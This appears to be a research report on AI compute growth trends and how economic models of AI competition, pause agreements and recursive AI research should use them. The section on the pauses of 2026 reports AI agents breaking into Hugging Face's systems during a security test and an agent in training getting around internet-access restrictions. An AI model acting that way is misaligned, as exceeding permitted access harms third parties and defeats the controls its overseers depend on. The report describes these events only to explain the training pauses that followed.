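Kumar and Manning assume that the world's compute for AI grows about 4.1x a year. This is a weighted average of a published forecast of 3.4x and the 6.3x seen in data on past training, with the forecast given three times as much weight. They assign 40% of the compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, then divide that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

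Few closed models released since early 2025 have a public compute estimate, so outsiders can't properly check the forecasts for the two lower thresholds, and any count is a minimum. For the highest threshold, Epoch AI knows of no run larger than Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A count of zero is below the forecast median of two for the end of 2026 but within the forecast range.

The model's 90% ranges contain every actual count from 2020 to 2023. This is weak support, because Kumar and Manning fitted the model to data from the same years.

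Their forecast of how many models will be near the frontier is more useful for a model of competition. They expect the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest one to stay at about 15 a year through 2028, with ranges from 6 to 35. By contrast, the number above a fixed threshold grows at an accelerating rate, as it also does in a projection by Epoch AI. The near-frontier forecast is stable partly because it assumes that the largest run takes between 5% and 50% of all training compute. If one developer's share rose well above that, it would have fewer close rivals.

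### The supply of chips

Leading developers can expand their compute faster than the chip industry grows only by taking a larger share of its output. In May 2026, Epoch AI illustrated how long this could last. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute grows 4x a year while the world total grows 3x. Their share then rises by a factor of 4/3 each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

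The result is sensitive to how fast the world's computing capacity grows. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put that growth at 2.6x over the previous year, below the 3x in the illustration.

| Growth in world compute | Time for the share to double | Time until the two would need every chip |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.4 years | 5.6 years |
| 2.6x | 1.6 years | 3.7 years |
| 2x | 1 year | 2.3 years |

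Epoch put the two companies' actual share at 15–20% at the end of 2025. Counting from then, the last column gives dates from spring 2028 to mid-2031. In practice, the companies would reach the limit sooner, because Google, Meta and others also want chips. If five developers already had half of the world's compute, and their compute grew 4x a year while the world's grew 3x, they would need all of it after 2.4 years.

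As developers approach this limit, a modeller can no longer set their growth rates independently. If two companies use nearly all the chips, they can't both grow faster than the industry, and one can gain share only if the other loses it.

Supply was already tight in 2026. Epoch noted in May that the price of an hour of GPU time had risen by about 30% that year. A developer that tripled its spending and paid the higher price for all its capacity would get only 2.3 times as many chip-hours.

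OpenAI's plans imply slightly slower growth in power. It expects its data centres to reach a low double-digit number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, their power will have grown 2.5x a year from the end of 2025, down from about 3x a year before. If it kept tripling every year, it would reach about 50 GW by the end of 2028. In July 2026, AI computing worldwide drew tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state, according to Epoch AI.

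At the largest single sites, power has grown more slowly than computing capacity. Epoch AI found that the record for power doubled every ten months from mid-2024 (2.3x a year), while the record for computing capacity doubled every seven. This implies that capacity per watt improved by about 1.4x a year. These figures measure how fast developers have built and don't establish a maximum.

### Money

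Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If the leading developers already used most of the world's chips, chip production would have to grow 4x a year for their compute to keep growing at that rate. Chip performance per dollar improves 1.49x a year, so spending would have to grow about 2.7x a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7.2 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of today's world output. Epoch concludes that such growth would be possible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy.

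The companies that build most of the data centres are also running out of spare cash. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, issue shares or use savings. Epoch AI's study of Anthropic suggests that this needn't stop growth soon, but a company can spend more than it earns for a few years more easily than it can nearly triple its spending every year.

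AI compute would keep growing even if spending on it stopped growing. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute has just tripled in a year, spending then stays flat, chips keep improving by 1.49x a year, and no chips retire. The stock would double in the first year, then grow 1.7x in the second and 1.6x in the third. A modeller who treats the spending limit as a sudden stop in compute growth would therefore exaggerate its effect.

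Local opposition has had a smaller effect so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that opposition led American developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years. The $85 billion is less than a tenth of annual AI capital spending at the 2026 rate.

### The length of a training run

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4x longer each year and would last a full year by about March 2029. The article's summary gives a 90% range of 2026 to 2036 for that date, while its detailed analysis gives February 2028 to November 2030.

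Epoch treats a year as the practical maximum for a training run, but the limit could be shorter because a long run commits the developer to ageing technology. Suppose a developer must finish by a fixed date and can't change its chips, methods or budget after it starts. Starting later gives it better technology but less training time. If the effective compute available at the start grows at a continuous rate g per year (the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor), the run that achieves the most lasts 1/g years.

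| What improves while the developer waits | Growth factor per year | Best length of run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.4 | 3 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 3.8 | 9 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budget | 13 | just under 5 months |

The table uses growth of 2.7x for algorithms and 3.5x for budgets. Its last row is close to the result of Epoch's most aggressive scenario, in which training runs shouldn't exceed six months. Competition can shorten runs further, since a rival may release a better model before a run ends.

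If training runs stopped getting longer and developers didn't add chips any faster, training compute would grow about 3.2x a year by this article's trends, rather than the 2.4x implied by Epoch's split of compute growth. The limit on run length would rise if chips and algorithms improved more slowly and budgets grew more slowly, because longer runs would then be worthwhile. Those longer runs would partly offset the slowdown.

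### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems could speed up progress by helping to design their successors. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this feedback would be strong enough to keep accelerating without more researchers or compute. They express each link as an elasticity. In their main calculation, the condition is:

**return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1**

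An improvement in AI can lead to further improvements, and whether these grow or shrink depends on the product of three terms. The first is the long-run gain in algorithmic efficiency from more research effort. The second is how much more research gets done when AI systems become more capable, and the third is how much capability rises when algorithms improve. Each round of improvement is larger than the last if the product is above 1, and smaller if it is below 1.

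Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first term by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, so the term is 1. They estimate the third term from the ECI, which rises by about 4.5 points with each doubling of effective compute. This gives an elasticity of 6.5, because they define capability as the exponential of the index. The condition then holds if each extra ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

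Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per ECI point. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the productivity benefit was unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. They think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, and it describes the effect on staff rather than on research as a whole, which also needs compute for experiments.

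A feedback loop that can't sustain itself can still increase efficiency gains. At 9% per point, the product of the three terms is about 0.56. If research effort from outside the loop doubled and the elasticities stayed constant, efficiency would eventually rise almost fivefold, compared with twofold without the feedback. A historical growth rate already includes some of this feedback, so adding the full effect to it would count part of it twice.

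The finding that the loop is too weak also depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest figure Cunningham and colleagues list, and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, so the estimated 9% would be enough. But the other inputs would probably change too, because analysts who attribute more of the observed progress to algorithms generally infer a smaller effect of extra compute, which raises the threshold again.

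In the basic version of the model, if two developers have the same staff and compute but one starts with better algorithms, the other catches up in proportional terms when the feedback is below the threshold. Above the threshold, the leader's efficiency grows faster because it is ahead, so a small initial lead widens.

The feedback seems to be getting stronger, though the two figures Cunningham and colleagues cite both come from companies describing their own products. OpenAI said the share of its research compute used for internal coding with AI grew a hundredfold in six months. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, its Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

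An acceleration could also be brief, because AI systems may improve only some parts of the work. Suppose two processes each use half of the training compute, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. The total compute needed falls by just under half, and further gains in that process save almost no compute. Shortages of data or experimental compute could weaken the loop in the same way.

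In an August 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%. A modeller could include this acceleration as a separate scenario, since slightly raising the central growth rate would describe growth poorly whether or not the acceleration happened.

### What a slowdown would do

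*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates how long a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI capabilities. It assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, that ideas may get harder to find, and that experiments and training each use a constant share of R&D compute. It rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI researchers speed up progress without more compute.

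Slower growth in compute therefore slows algorithms as well as training runs. After a short adjustment, the growth rate of METR's time horizon is proportional to that of R&D compute:

**future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)**

All growth rates here are logarithmic. If compute growth halves, a time horizon that doubled every seven months doubles every fourteen.

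The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported in September 2025, and assumes the projected growth rate from 2029 to 2030 continues after that. Compute grows at close to its earlier rate until about 2028, then more slowly. The table compares the resulting dates with those from simply extending the time horizon trend.

| Length of task | Reliability | Delay |
|---|---|---|
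| One week | 50% | 2 years |
| One month | 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month | 80% | 7 years |
| One week, if returns to compute diminish | 50% | 7 years |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them comes after it begins. If the growth rate halved in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 on the old trend would arrive a year late, and one due in 2031 would arrive three years late.

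The main forecast assumes that a given percentage increase in compute always raises the time horizon by the same percentage. The test data, from two model families, fit slightly better if that effect shrinks as compute grows. Under that assumption, the delay for one-week tasks is seven years instead of two (last row of the table).

Including human researchers has little effect on the forecast. Using rough estimates for OpenAI, halving compute growth while staff growth continued would slow the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% when only compute is counted. AI researchers could make a larger difference, but the forecast excludes them by assumption.

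The calendar dates are less reliable than the mechanism, because they assume that the horizon doubles every seven months. If it grew faster before 2028, developers would reach more milestones before the slowdown, and the delays would be shorter. The forecast can't be tested against 2026 spending, because the projected slowdown hasn't begun.

A slowdown that affected every developer equally would also put followers further behind the leader in time. If effective compute grows 13.5x a year, a follower with a quarter of the leader's effective compute is 6.4 months behind. If the logarithmic growth rate halved for both, the same follower would be almost 13 months behind.

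### The pauses of 2026

Developers can also interrupt a trend themselves. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a security test, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped using higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

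OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access. This time it said it would stop all other training, testing and use of its most capable models when these involved tools, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

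By 17 November, Epoch AI had tested both GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. New models therefore followed within months, but this doesn't show when OpenAI resumed all of its training.

A two-week pause hardly affects the long-run trend. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a two-week pause leaves it about 6% lower than it would have been, and a three-month pause leaves it a third lower. A short pause can have a much larger effect on a race, since a developer with a two-month lead that pauses alone for two weeks loses about a quarter of that lead. If every developer pauses, the order stays the same. A growth rate fitted to earlier releases can't predict either kind of pause, because it doesn't account for safety incidents or the decisions that follow them.

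## How do existing models of AI competition use these figures?

Some models of AI competition use no compute or cost data and let developers choose an abstract speed. Others take a growth rate for compute from outside the model. A third group calculates developers' spending from their expected gains. The difference matters most for predicting the effects of a new rival, a subsidy or an agreement, because each could change how much developers spend.

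### Models in which developers choose a speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which each developer decides once how much safety to give up for a better chance of finishing first. Newer models let rivals react to each other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had people play a race of this kind in pairs. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had language models play the same game.

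Each player stands for an AI company. In every round, both players choose at the same time between Safe, which moves a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe, which moves it 1.5 steps. The race lasts at least five rounds and ends with a probability of 20% after the fifth and every later round, so it takes nine rounds on average. The company that has gone further wins 100 points, and tied companies split them. Each round also pays a few points:

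| Own choice | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The winner may then lose everything. The probability of this is the share of rounds in which it played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90% for each race. The loser always keeps its round payments.

Even at the highest of these risks, a company has a strong incentive to edge ahead. Against a rival that always plays Safe, a company that also plays Safe for nine rounds gets 59 points. With a maximum risk of 90%, a company that plays Unsafe just once wins the whole prize and expects about 99 points, while one that plays Unsafe every round expects only 12.

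The speed of 1.5 hardly affects these results. Both companies play the same number of rounds, so the one that plays Unsafe more often wins, whether an Unsafe step is worth 1.1 or 5. Under the game's payment formula, raising the speed from 1.5 to 5 would increase the largest round payment from 2.4 points to 3.3, which is tiny compared with the prize. A step also doesn't correspond to any amount of compute, or a round to any number of months, so replacing 1.5 with a measured growth rate wouldn't make the game a forecast of when someone wins.

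The game can show which way behaviour changes. Fernández Domingos and Han ran a planned test of whether people play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk is 90% than when it is 60%, and found no difference. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 players, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high when the rival had just played it. Players who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

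This game provides weaker evidence about the effect of the number of rivals. Pham and colleagues tested races with three to five language models and found that Unsafe play didn't rise or fall steadily with the number of players. The pattern varied between models, and a model could recall the rules correctly yet miscalculate its payoffs. Pham and colleagues also stress that the game doesn't fully represent a real AI company.

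*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed in continuous time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above the safety level, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Until a disaster occurs, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns e^(αA − βB), so its profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

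In the simplest case, the risk of disaster is a constant h per year whenever capability is ahead of safety. Two tied firms then do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing forever if:

**h > (1 − g) × (α − β)**

The left side is the risk they avoid, and the right side is the profit growth they give up. If racing together would increase both firms' profits by 10% a year, and safety advances at half of full speed, keeping pace is better when the risk is above 5% a year.

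Each firm may still want to pull ahead alone. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for equilibria, in which neither firm gains by changing its plan. Of racing and keeping pace, only racing is an equilibrium at low risk, both are at intermediate risk, and only keeping pace is at high risk. Faster safety progress favours restraint. A longer delay between developing a capability and releasing it makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices.

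This model can make almost no use of compute data. It defines the top speed as 1 and assumes development costs nothing, so chip prices and budgets can't affect the outcome. To get a date from it, a modeller would need to know how fast safety advances relative to capability, which compute data don't measure.

### Models that feed in a compute trend

Gan's model of a leading and a following country can produce dates because it takes the growth of compute from outside, as the "meek models" comparison does. It covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from the first to the second. Its progress follows this rule:

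**progress per month = research productivity × √(compute used for research)**

Research productivity rises tenfold over the period because better AI helps with research. Compute doubles every six months, but research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles only every twelve. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. This learning closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month.

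Gan uses the model to ask how long the two countries could keep an agreement to pause. The gap in capability stays the same during a pause, but both countries keep adding chips, so the later a country breaks the agreement, the faster it can advance. The follower would need 12 months to catch the paused leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after the pause had lasted 24 months.

A game between the two governments turns this shrinking time into an end date. Each government gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly while the other keeps pausing. Inspectors catch a cheat at a rate of m findings a month, and monitoring costs each country 27 × m. If the other side has w months in which to respond, the agreement has to meet two conditions:

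- Cheating must not pay, which requires m ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) / w, or 0.383 / w. The 2.2 and 1.5 are what a country gains over a race by cheating undetected and by cooperating.
- Monitoring must not cost more than cooperation is worth, which requires m ≤ 1.5 / 27, or 0.056.

Both can hold only if w is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level after 18.9 months, after which the agreement is no longer worthwhile.

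A six-month doubling time means growth of 4x a year, close to the growth of OpenAI's total capacity from 2023 to 2025. World chip sales have grown more slowly since 2024, doubling about every nine months. With that doubling time, research capacity would double every 18 months instead of every 12. The table compares the two cases. In the slower case, the follower's parameters are refitted so that it still starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that halts.

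| Result | Compute doubles every 6 months | Compute doubles every 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-up time after 12 months of pause | 8.6 months | 9.6 months |
| Catch-up time after 24 months of pause | 5.7 months | 7.4 months |
| Last month in which the agreement can hold | 18.9 | about 27 |
| The same for equal rivals, if a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 | 17.1 |
| Lead needed to start an agreement, if the follower has equal compute and learns nothing from the leader | 11.6 months | 9.4 months |

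With the slower trend, a nine-month doubling, the agreement lasts about eight months longer. It would still hold at month 24, when it fails in Gan's version. In both versions, the time to respond shrinks, and more evenly matched rivals have less of it. A follower six months behind that keeps pace entirely through its own research would need only six months to catch up under either trend, so an agreement with it could never start.

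Other inputs shift the end date just as much as the compute trend, and there is less evidence for them. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after detecting a breach, the last workable date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9. Shortening the compute doubling time to three months has the same effect. Halving the cost of monitoring moves the date to month 31.8. Gan acknowledges that there is no evidence to guide the values governments place on survival and control, so better compute data would improve one input but would not make the end date a forecast.

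The model also compares ways to lengthen a lead. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip export controls, raises its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader, which represents greater secrecy, raises the catch-up time to 14.9 months. The larger effect of secrecy depends on the model's assumption that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader, a share that has not been measured.

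### Models in which spending is a decision

*GATE* has the most detailed account of how investment becomes effective compute, but it has no rival developers. A single imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment in chips, research and other capital, aiming to maximise the value of consumption over time. Expanding quickly costs extra, so the planner can't build everything at once. Epoch AI chose a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work. An optional setting makes the planner undervalue research that benefits others, which imitates one failing of real markets but doesn't add competition. Epoch AI designed the part that turns investment into compute so that other models can use it separately, so a modeller could combine it with a model of competing firms.

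A company that sells AI appears in Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, but it is a monopoly. It chooses the number of parameters n, the number of training tokens d and the number of tokens t that it sells to customers:

**profit = price × t − (6nd + 2nt) / E**

E is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, so the last term is the cost of training and running the model. Customers pay more for a better model, and the parameter γ sets how quickly this effect diminishes as quality rises. At γ = −1, the price they will pay rises in proportion to quality. At γ = 0, it rises with the logarithm of quality, so each further improvement adds less to the price.

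Hao and Merrill then test whether real developers spend too much. They use Epoch AI's annual growth rates of 5x for training compute, 1.37x for FLOP per dollar and 3x for algorithmic efficiency. They calculate that, at γ = 0, the most profitable training budget grows by at most 3 × 1.37 = 4.11x a year, and conclude that 5x growth is too fast.

That comparison mixes units, because the 5x is in FLOP and the 4.11x is in dollars. In dollars, observed growth is 5 / 1.37 = 3.65x, which is below the limit. This doesn't show that developers spend the right amount, because 4.11x is only an upper limit. For values of γ just above or below zero, Hao and Merrill's other formula gives a limit close to 1.37x. Under that formula, 3.65x growth can be profitable only if γ is about −0.62 or lower, and they report −0.77. The test therefore depends mainly on how much customers value better models, which nobody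 has measured well.

The model is more useful for showing how spending responds to technology. If chips stopped improving, increasing training compute fivefold a year would require spending to grow fivefold a year too, which is above the limit for every value of γ that Hao and Merrill allow. If training data ran out, cheaper chips would reduce the best training budget, since the company would have nothing more to train on. A model with a fixed spending trend would not capture either response. But the company in Hao and Merrill's model is a monopoly, so it never spends to beat a rival, and they leave competition to future work.

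Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, combine investment decisions with competition. Several companies invest in capability and sell access to their models. Company i has capability K_i and charges price p_i, and its market share is:

**share = K_i^θ × e^(−p_i) / the sum of the same expression for all companies**

The parameter θ measures how strongly customers prefer the more capable model. If θ is 2 and two companies charge the same price, the one whose model is 20% more capable gets 59% of the market.

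A company's model loses value when others improve, even if the model itself doesn't change. For a leader that stops investing, the part of this loss caused by the advancing technological frontier is:

**yearly loss of value = [1 + θ × (1 − 1/N)] × growth of the frontier**

N is the number of companies. With θ at 2, the bracket is 2 for two companies and 2.6 for five, so this part of the loss is 30% faster with five. So competition forces companies to keep investing just to stay where they are. Zhang and Zhang treat the frontier's growth as an outside input, which means extra rivals put more pressure on each company but don't speed up the frontier. Their paper is an unfinished draft with missing references, and they argue for some important parameter values instead of estimating them.

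*Power Couple?* shows how a policy can change how much compute a developer wants. A government decides how much renewable power to make available, and a developer then chooses how capable an AI to build. If the value of capability rises at least as fast as the energy it needs, the developer uses the extra clean power to build a more capable system and may keep burning fossil fuel. A forecast that kept compute on its old trend would therefore overestimate the fall in emissions, because it would assume that the new power replaces fossil fuel. In an extension with two developers, competition reduces profit margins and makes both more sensitive to energy costs.

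Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager also treat spending as a decision in their work on compute pricing and the "safety tax". They study how the price of compute affects what competing developers spend on safety.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a pattern in past data can stop holding when a government bases policy on it, because people change their behaviour in response to the policy. He was criticising the large statistical models that governments used at the time. In past data, for example, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. But a government could not permanently reduce unemployment by allowing more inflation, because once workers and companies expected higher inflation, they would build it into wages and prices, and the benefit for employment would disappear.

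The same objection applies to compute trends. Developers have increased their spending several-fold a year partly because their rivals were doing so. If a model changes the number of rivals, adds a subsidy or imposes an agreement but keeps this growth fixed, it leaves out the change in spending it is supposed to study.

The contest from the first section shows how large the error can be. Each developer's chance of winning a $100 billion prize equals its share of total spending. With N equal developers, each one spends $100 billion × (N − 1) / N²:

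| Developers | Spending by each | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 billion | $50 billion |
| 3 | $22 billion | $67 billion |
| 5 | $16 billion | $80 billion |

When a third developer joins, each of the first two cuts its budget by 11%, but total spending still rises by a third. A modeller who held each budget at $25 billion would predict a 50% rise, and one who held total spending fixed would predict none.

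An analyst could fit the correct growth rate for spending both before and after a new rival enters and still be wrong about the rival's effect. If the prize tripled every year, two developers' budgets would triple too, and the trend would be perfectly steady. A third developer's entry would shift the level of spending once, after which budgets would go back to tripling. Data from before the entry wouldn't reveal the mistake.

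In the two-developer contest, a subsidy changes both developers' budgets, which a model with fixed budgets would not capture. If a government pays half of one developer's costs, that developer increases its total spending from $25 billion to $44 billion, including the government's share. The other developer cuts its budget from $25 billion to $22 billion because it now has less chance of winning.

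The objection also affects Gan's end date for an agreement, and Gan lists it as a limitation. In the baseline, half of all compute goes to research that makes AI more capable, and a pause frees that half for other uses. If developers moved it to those uses, and the compute for them kept doubling every six months, developers could go six months without buying chips. The last workable date would then move from month 18.9 to month 24.9. But a government that expected the agreement to fail might stockpile chips, which would make the date earlier. The fixed trend could therefore put Gan's date too early or too late.

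### Why a fixed trend can still be reasonable

Developers can't change their computing capacity quickly. Anthropic usually books it 12 to 18 months ahead, and while chips are scarce, part of any extra spending goes to higher prices. A fixed path for total capacity is therefore a fair approximation for the next year or so, even if the race has just changed.

A pure forecast can use a fixed trend for longer than a policy comparison can. If developers' incentives don't change, the Lucas critique gives no reason to expect the trend to break, although limits on chips, money or power might still break it.

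The defence is much weaker for the compute in a single training run. A developer can move chips between research, training and customers far faster than it can build a data centre, as the pauses of 2026 showed. It can also gain chips quickly by renting them, as Anthropic did when it rented the Colossus 1 site from SpaceX. Contracts therefore limit the industry's total compute more firmly than they limit the share any one rival can use.

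Gan's end date of month 18.9 is just beyond the period that contracts cover, since Anthropic typically books capacity for 12 to 18 months. The slower trend gives a date of about month 27, which is well beyond it. If developers expect an agreed pause a year before it begins, they may also sign smaller contracts during that year, so that compute growth is already slower when the pause starts.

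## How should the trends be put into a model?

A modeller has to turn the published rates into consistent inputs, give each one a realistic range, and find out which ones affect the answer. In the worked example below, the growth rates hardly affect how many months the leader is ahead, but they largely determine whether one developer or several can afford a frontier training run in four years.

The procedure has eight steps. In the table, "published" marks steps that forecasters or AI researchers already use, and "inference" marks steps that follow from the arithmetic and evidence in the earlier sections, without a source that recommends them.

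| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose the data series that measures the model's variable | Inference |
| 2. Choose a window and test it for a break | Published |
| 3. Use a range wider than the regression interval | Published; the exact width is a judgement |
| 4. Make spending, price-performance and efficiency satisfy the identity | Inference |
| 5. Separate shared growth from growth peculiar to one developer | Published for levels, inference for growth rates |
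| 6. Let growth change when a limit binds | Published |
| 7. Test the method on years held back from it | Published |
| 8. Rank the inputs and report which conclusions survive | Published |

In this example, two hypothetical developers compete for a prize that goes to whoever first completes a training run of a given effective size. Today the leader can spend $5 billion on a single run and the follower $2.5 billion. They pay the same prices for compute and start with equally good algorithms.

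### How long is a lead?

Let E_L be the leader's effective compute and E_F the follower's, and suppose both grow by a factor of G each year. After t years the follower has E_F × G^t, so it reaches the leader's present level when E_F × G^t = E_L. Taking logarithms and solving for t gives:

**lead time in years = ln(E_L / E_F) / ln G**

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lead with 2 times the compute | Lead with 10 times the compute |
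|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 9.1 months | 30.2 months |
| 5x | 5.2 months | 17.2 months |
| 15x (5x compute and 3x efficiency) | 3.1 months | 10.2 months |

If a leader has twice a follower's compute and both grow at the same rate, faster growth shortens the time by which the follower lags. The follower still has to double its compute to reach the leader's present level, but it does so sooner. On a logarithmic chart, the two developers follow parallel lines. As the lines get steeper, the horizontal gap between them shrinks and the vertical gap stays the same.

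If the follower grows faster than the leader, it eventually draws level. With yearly growth factors G_F and G_L, this takes:

**years until level = ln(E_L / E_F) / ln(G_F / G_L)**

Suppose the leader's training compute grows 4x a year, the follower's grows 4.8x, and better algorithms give both another 3x a year in effective compute. The follower reaches the leader's present level in 3.1 months but needs 3.8 years to catch up, because the leader keeps improving too. The shared algorithmic progress doesn't change the catch-up date, because it speeds up both equally.

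That date depends heavily on the difference in growth rates. If the follower grew only 10% faster than the leader, it would need 7.3 years to catch up. The evidence on individual companies is far too rough to determine the difference. In 2025, OpenAI's capacity grew about 4.5x, while the range for Anthropic was 3.4x to 9.5x. A follower with half the leader's compute would never catch up if it grew 3.4x a year while the leader grew 4.5x, but it would catch up in eleven months if it grew 9.5x a year.

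The lead-time formula also assumes that the follower would keep improving at the same rate if the leader stopped. That is unrealistic if the follower learns from the leader. If the leader halts in a simplified version of Gan's model, with the follower's own research moving at a constant speed, then:

**catch-up time / lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u**

The lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The ratio u is the follower's progress from learning divided by its progress from its own research, measured when the leader halts. If u is 3.9, the follower takes twice as long as the lag to catch up, because it learns more slowly from the leader as the gap closes.

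Small errors in the lag greatly change the estimated share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader. If catching up takes 12 months, as Gan assumes, that share is 94% with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag. The lags measured for open-weight models cover much of the range between four and eight months.

### Choosing a series, a window and a range

The prize in the example depends on a single training run, so the model should use the trend in compute for final training runs. A model in which research speed decides the race should use R&D compute instead, and a model of how long companies can keep paying should use their total budgets.

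A modeller can check for the effects of mixing these series. Suppose final runs take 10% of a developer's compute today, and their compute grows 5x a year while the developer's total grows 4x. Their share then grows by a quarter each year, reaching 24% after four years and passing 100% in the eleventh. If nothing in the model explains this shift, the modeller has applied one of the growth rates to the wrong variable.

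The analyst also has to choose which years to use. The Chow test, a common test for a change in trend, checks whether two separate lines fit the data much better than one. If the analyst tries many dates and keeps the one with the strongest break, random scatter can look like a real change. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, addresses this by repeating the search on 1,000 resampled data sets. It reports how often the strongest break passes the usual 5% threshold and the range of growth rates after the break.

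Ho, Denain and colleagues tested how often their method for detecting breaks in a trend finds an acceleration that isn't there. In artificial data where AI capabilities improved steadily, it found one in 38% of cases on average. In the real data, it found a break at April 2024, after which capabilities grew 1.95 times as fast, just below the twofold increase they had set as the threshold for an acceleration. They recommend using the method alongside other evidence to flag possible changes.

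A simpler check is to leave out one model at a time. *Think Fast* (2026) finds that the length of task AI models can complete without reasoning in writing doubles every 373 days. Leaving out GPT-4 lowers the doubling time to 327 days, and leaving out GPT-3.5 raises it to 427. Both values are well inside the original interval of 167 to 691 days, so the small number of models is a bigger source of uncertainty than any single model.

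In the example, no break test can detect a slowdown in the most recent period, because too few closed models after early 2025 have compute estimates. The modeller has to choose a range wide enough to allow for one.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, offer a way to choose one. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the cost changes by its average trend plus a random shock, and later costs start from wherever the shock left it. In an ordinary trend line, by contrast, a shock affects one year and then disappears. If the data contain m yearly changes and the typical shock has size K, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is:

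**K² × (m − 1) / (m − 3) × (τ + τ² / m)**

The term τ comes from future shocks, and τ²/m comes from error in the estimated trend. With five yearly changes (m = 5), the typical error four years ahead (τ = 4) is about 2.4 times the error one year ahead. Farmer and Lafond also cite evidence that forecast ranges based on how well a model fitted past data are too narrow.

In their data, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. Their fitted line gives a typical yearly shock of about 0.32 in logarithms for a technology improving as fast as AI chips (1.49x a year), which is between their figures for transistors (0.24) and memory chips (0.38). Epoch's 1.49x trend starts in 2023, so the record is too short for the formula, which needs more than three yearly changes. If the modeller treats older chip data as part of the same trend and assumes 15 yearly changes, the 90% range for the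 next four years corresponds to growth of 1.1x to 2.1x a year.

Recent training compute has no comparable record, so its range has to be a judgement. The example uses a median of 4x a year and a 90% range of 2.5x to 6.4x. The low end matches the growth of worldwide chip sales, the median is close to the growth of OpenAI's capacity, and the high end is slightly above the top of Epoch's 4x to 6x interval for the largest training runs. For shared algorithmic efficiency, the median is 3x and the range is 1.5x to 6x. This range covers most central estimates for pre-training and the main estimate from test scores, but excludes the much higher catch-up rates.

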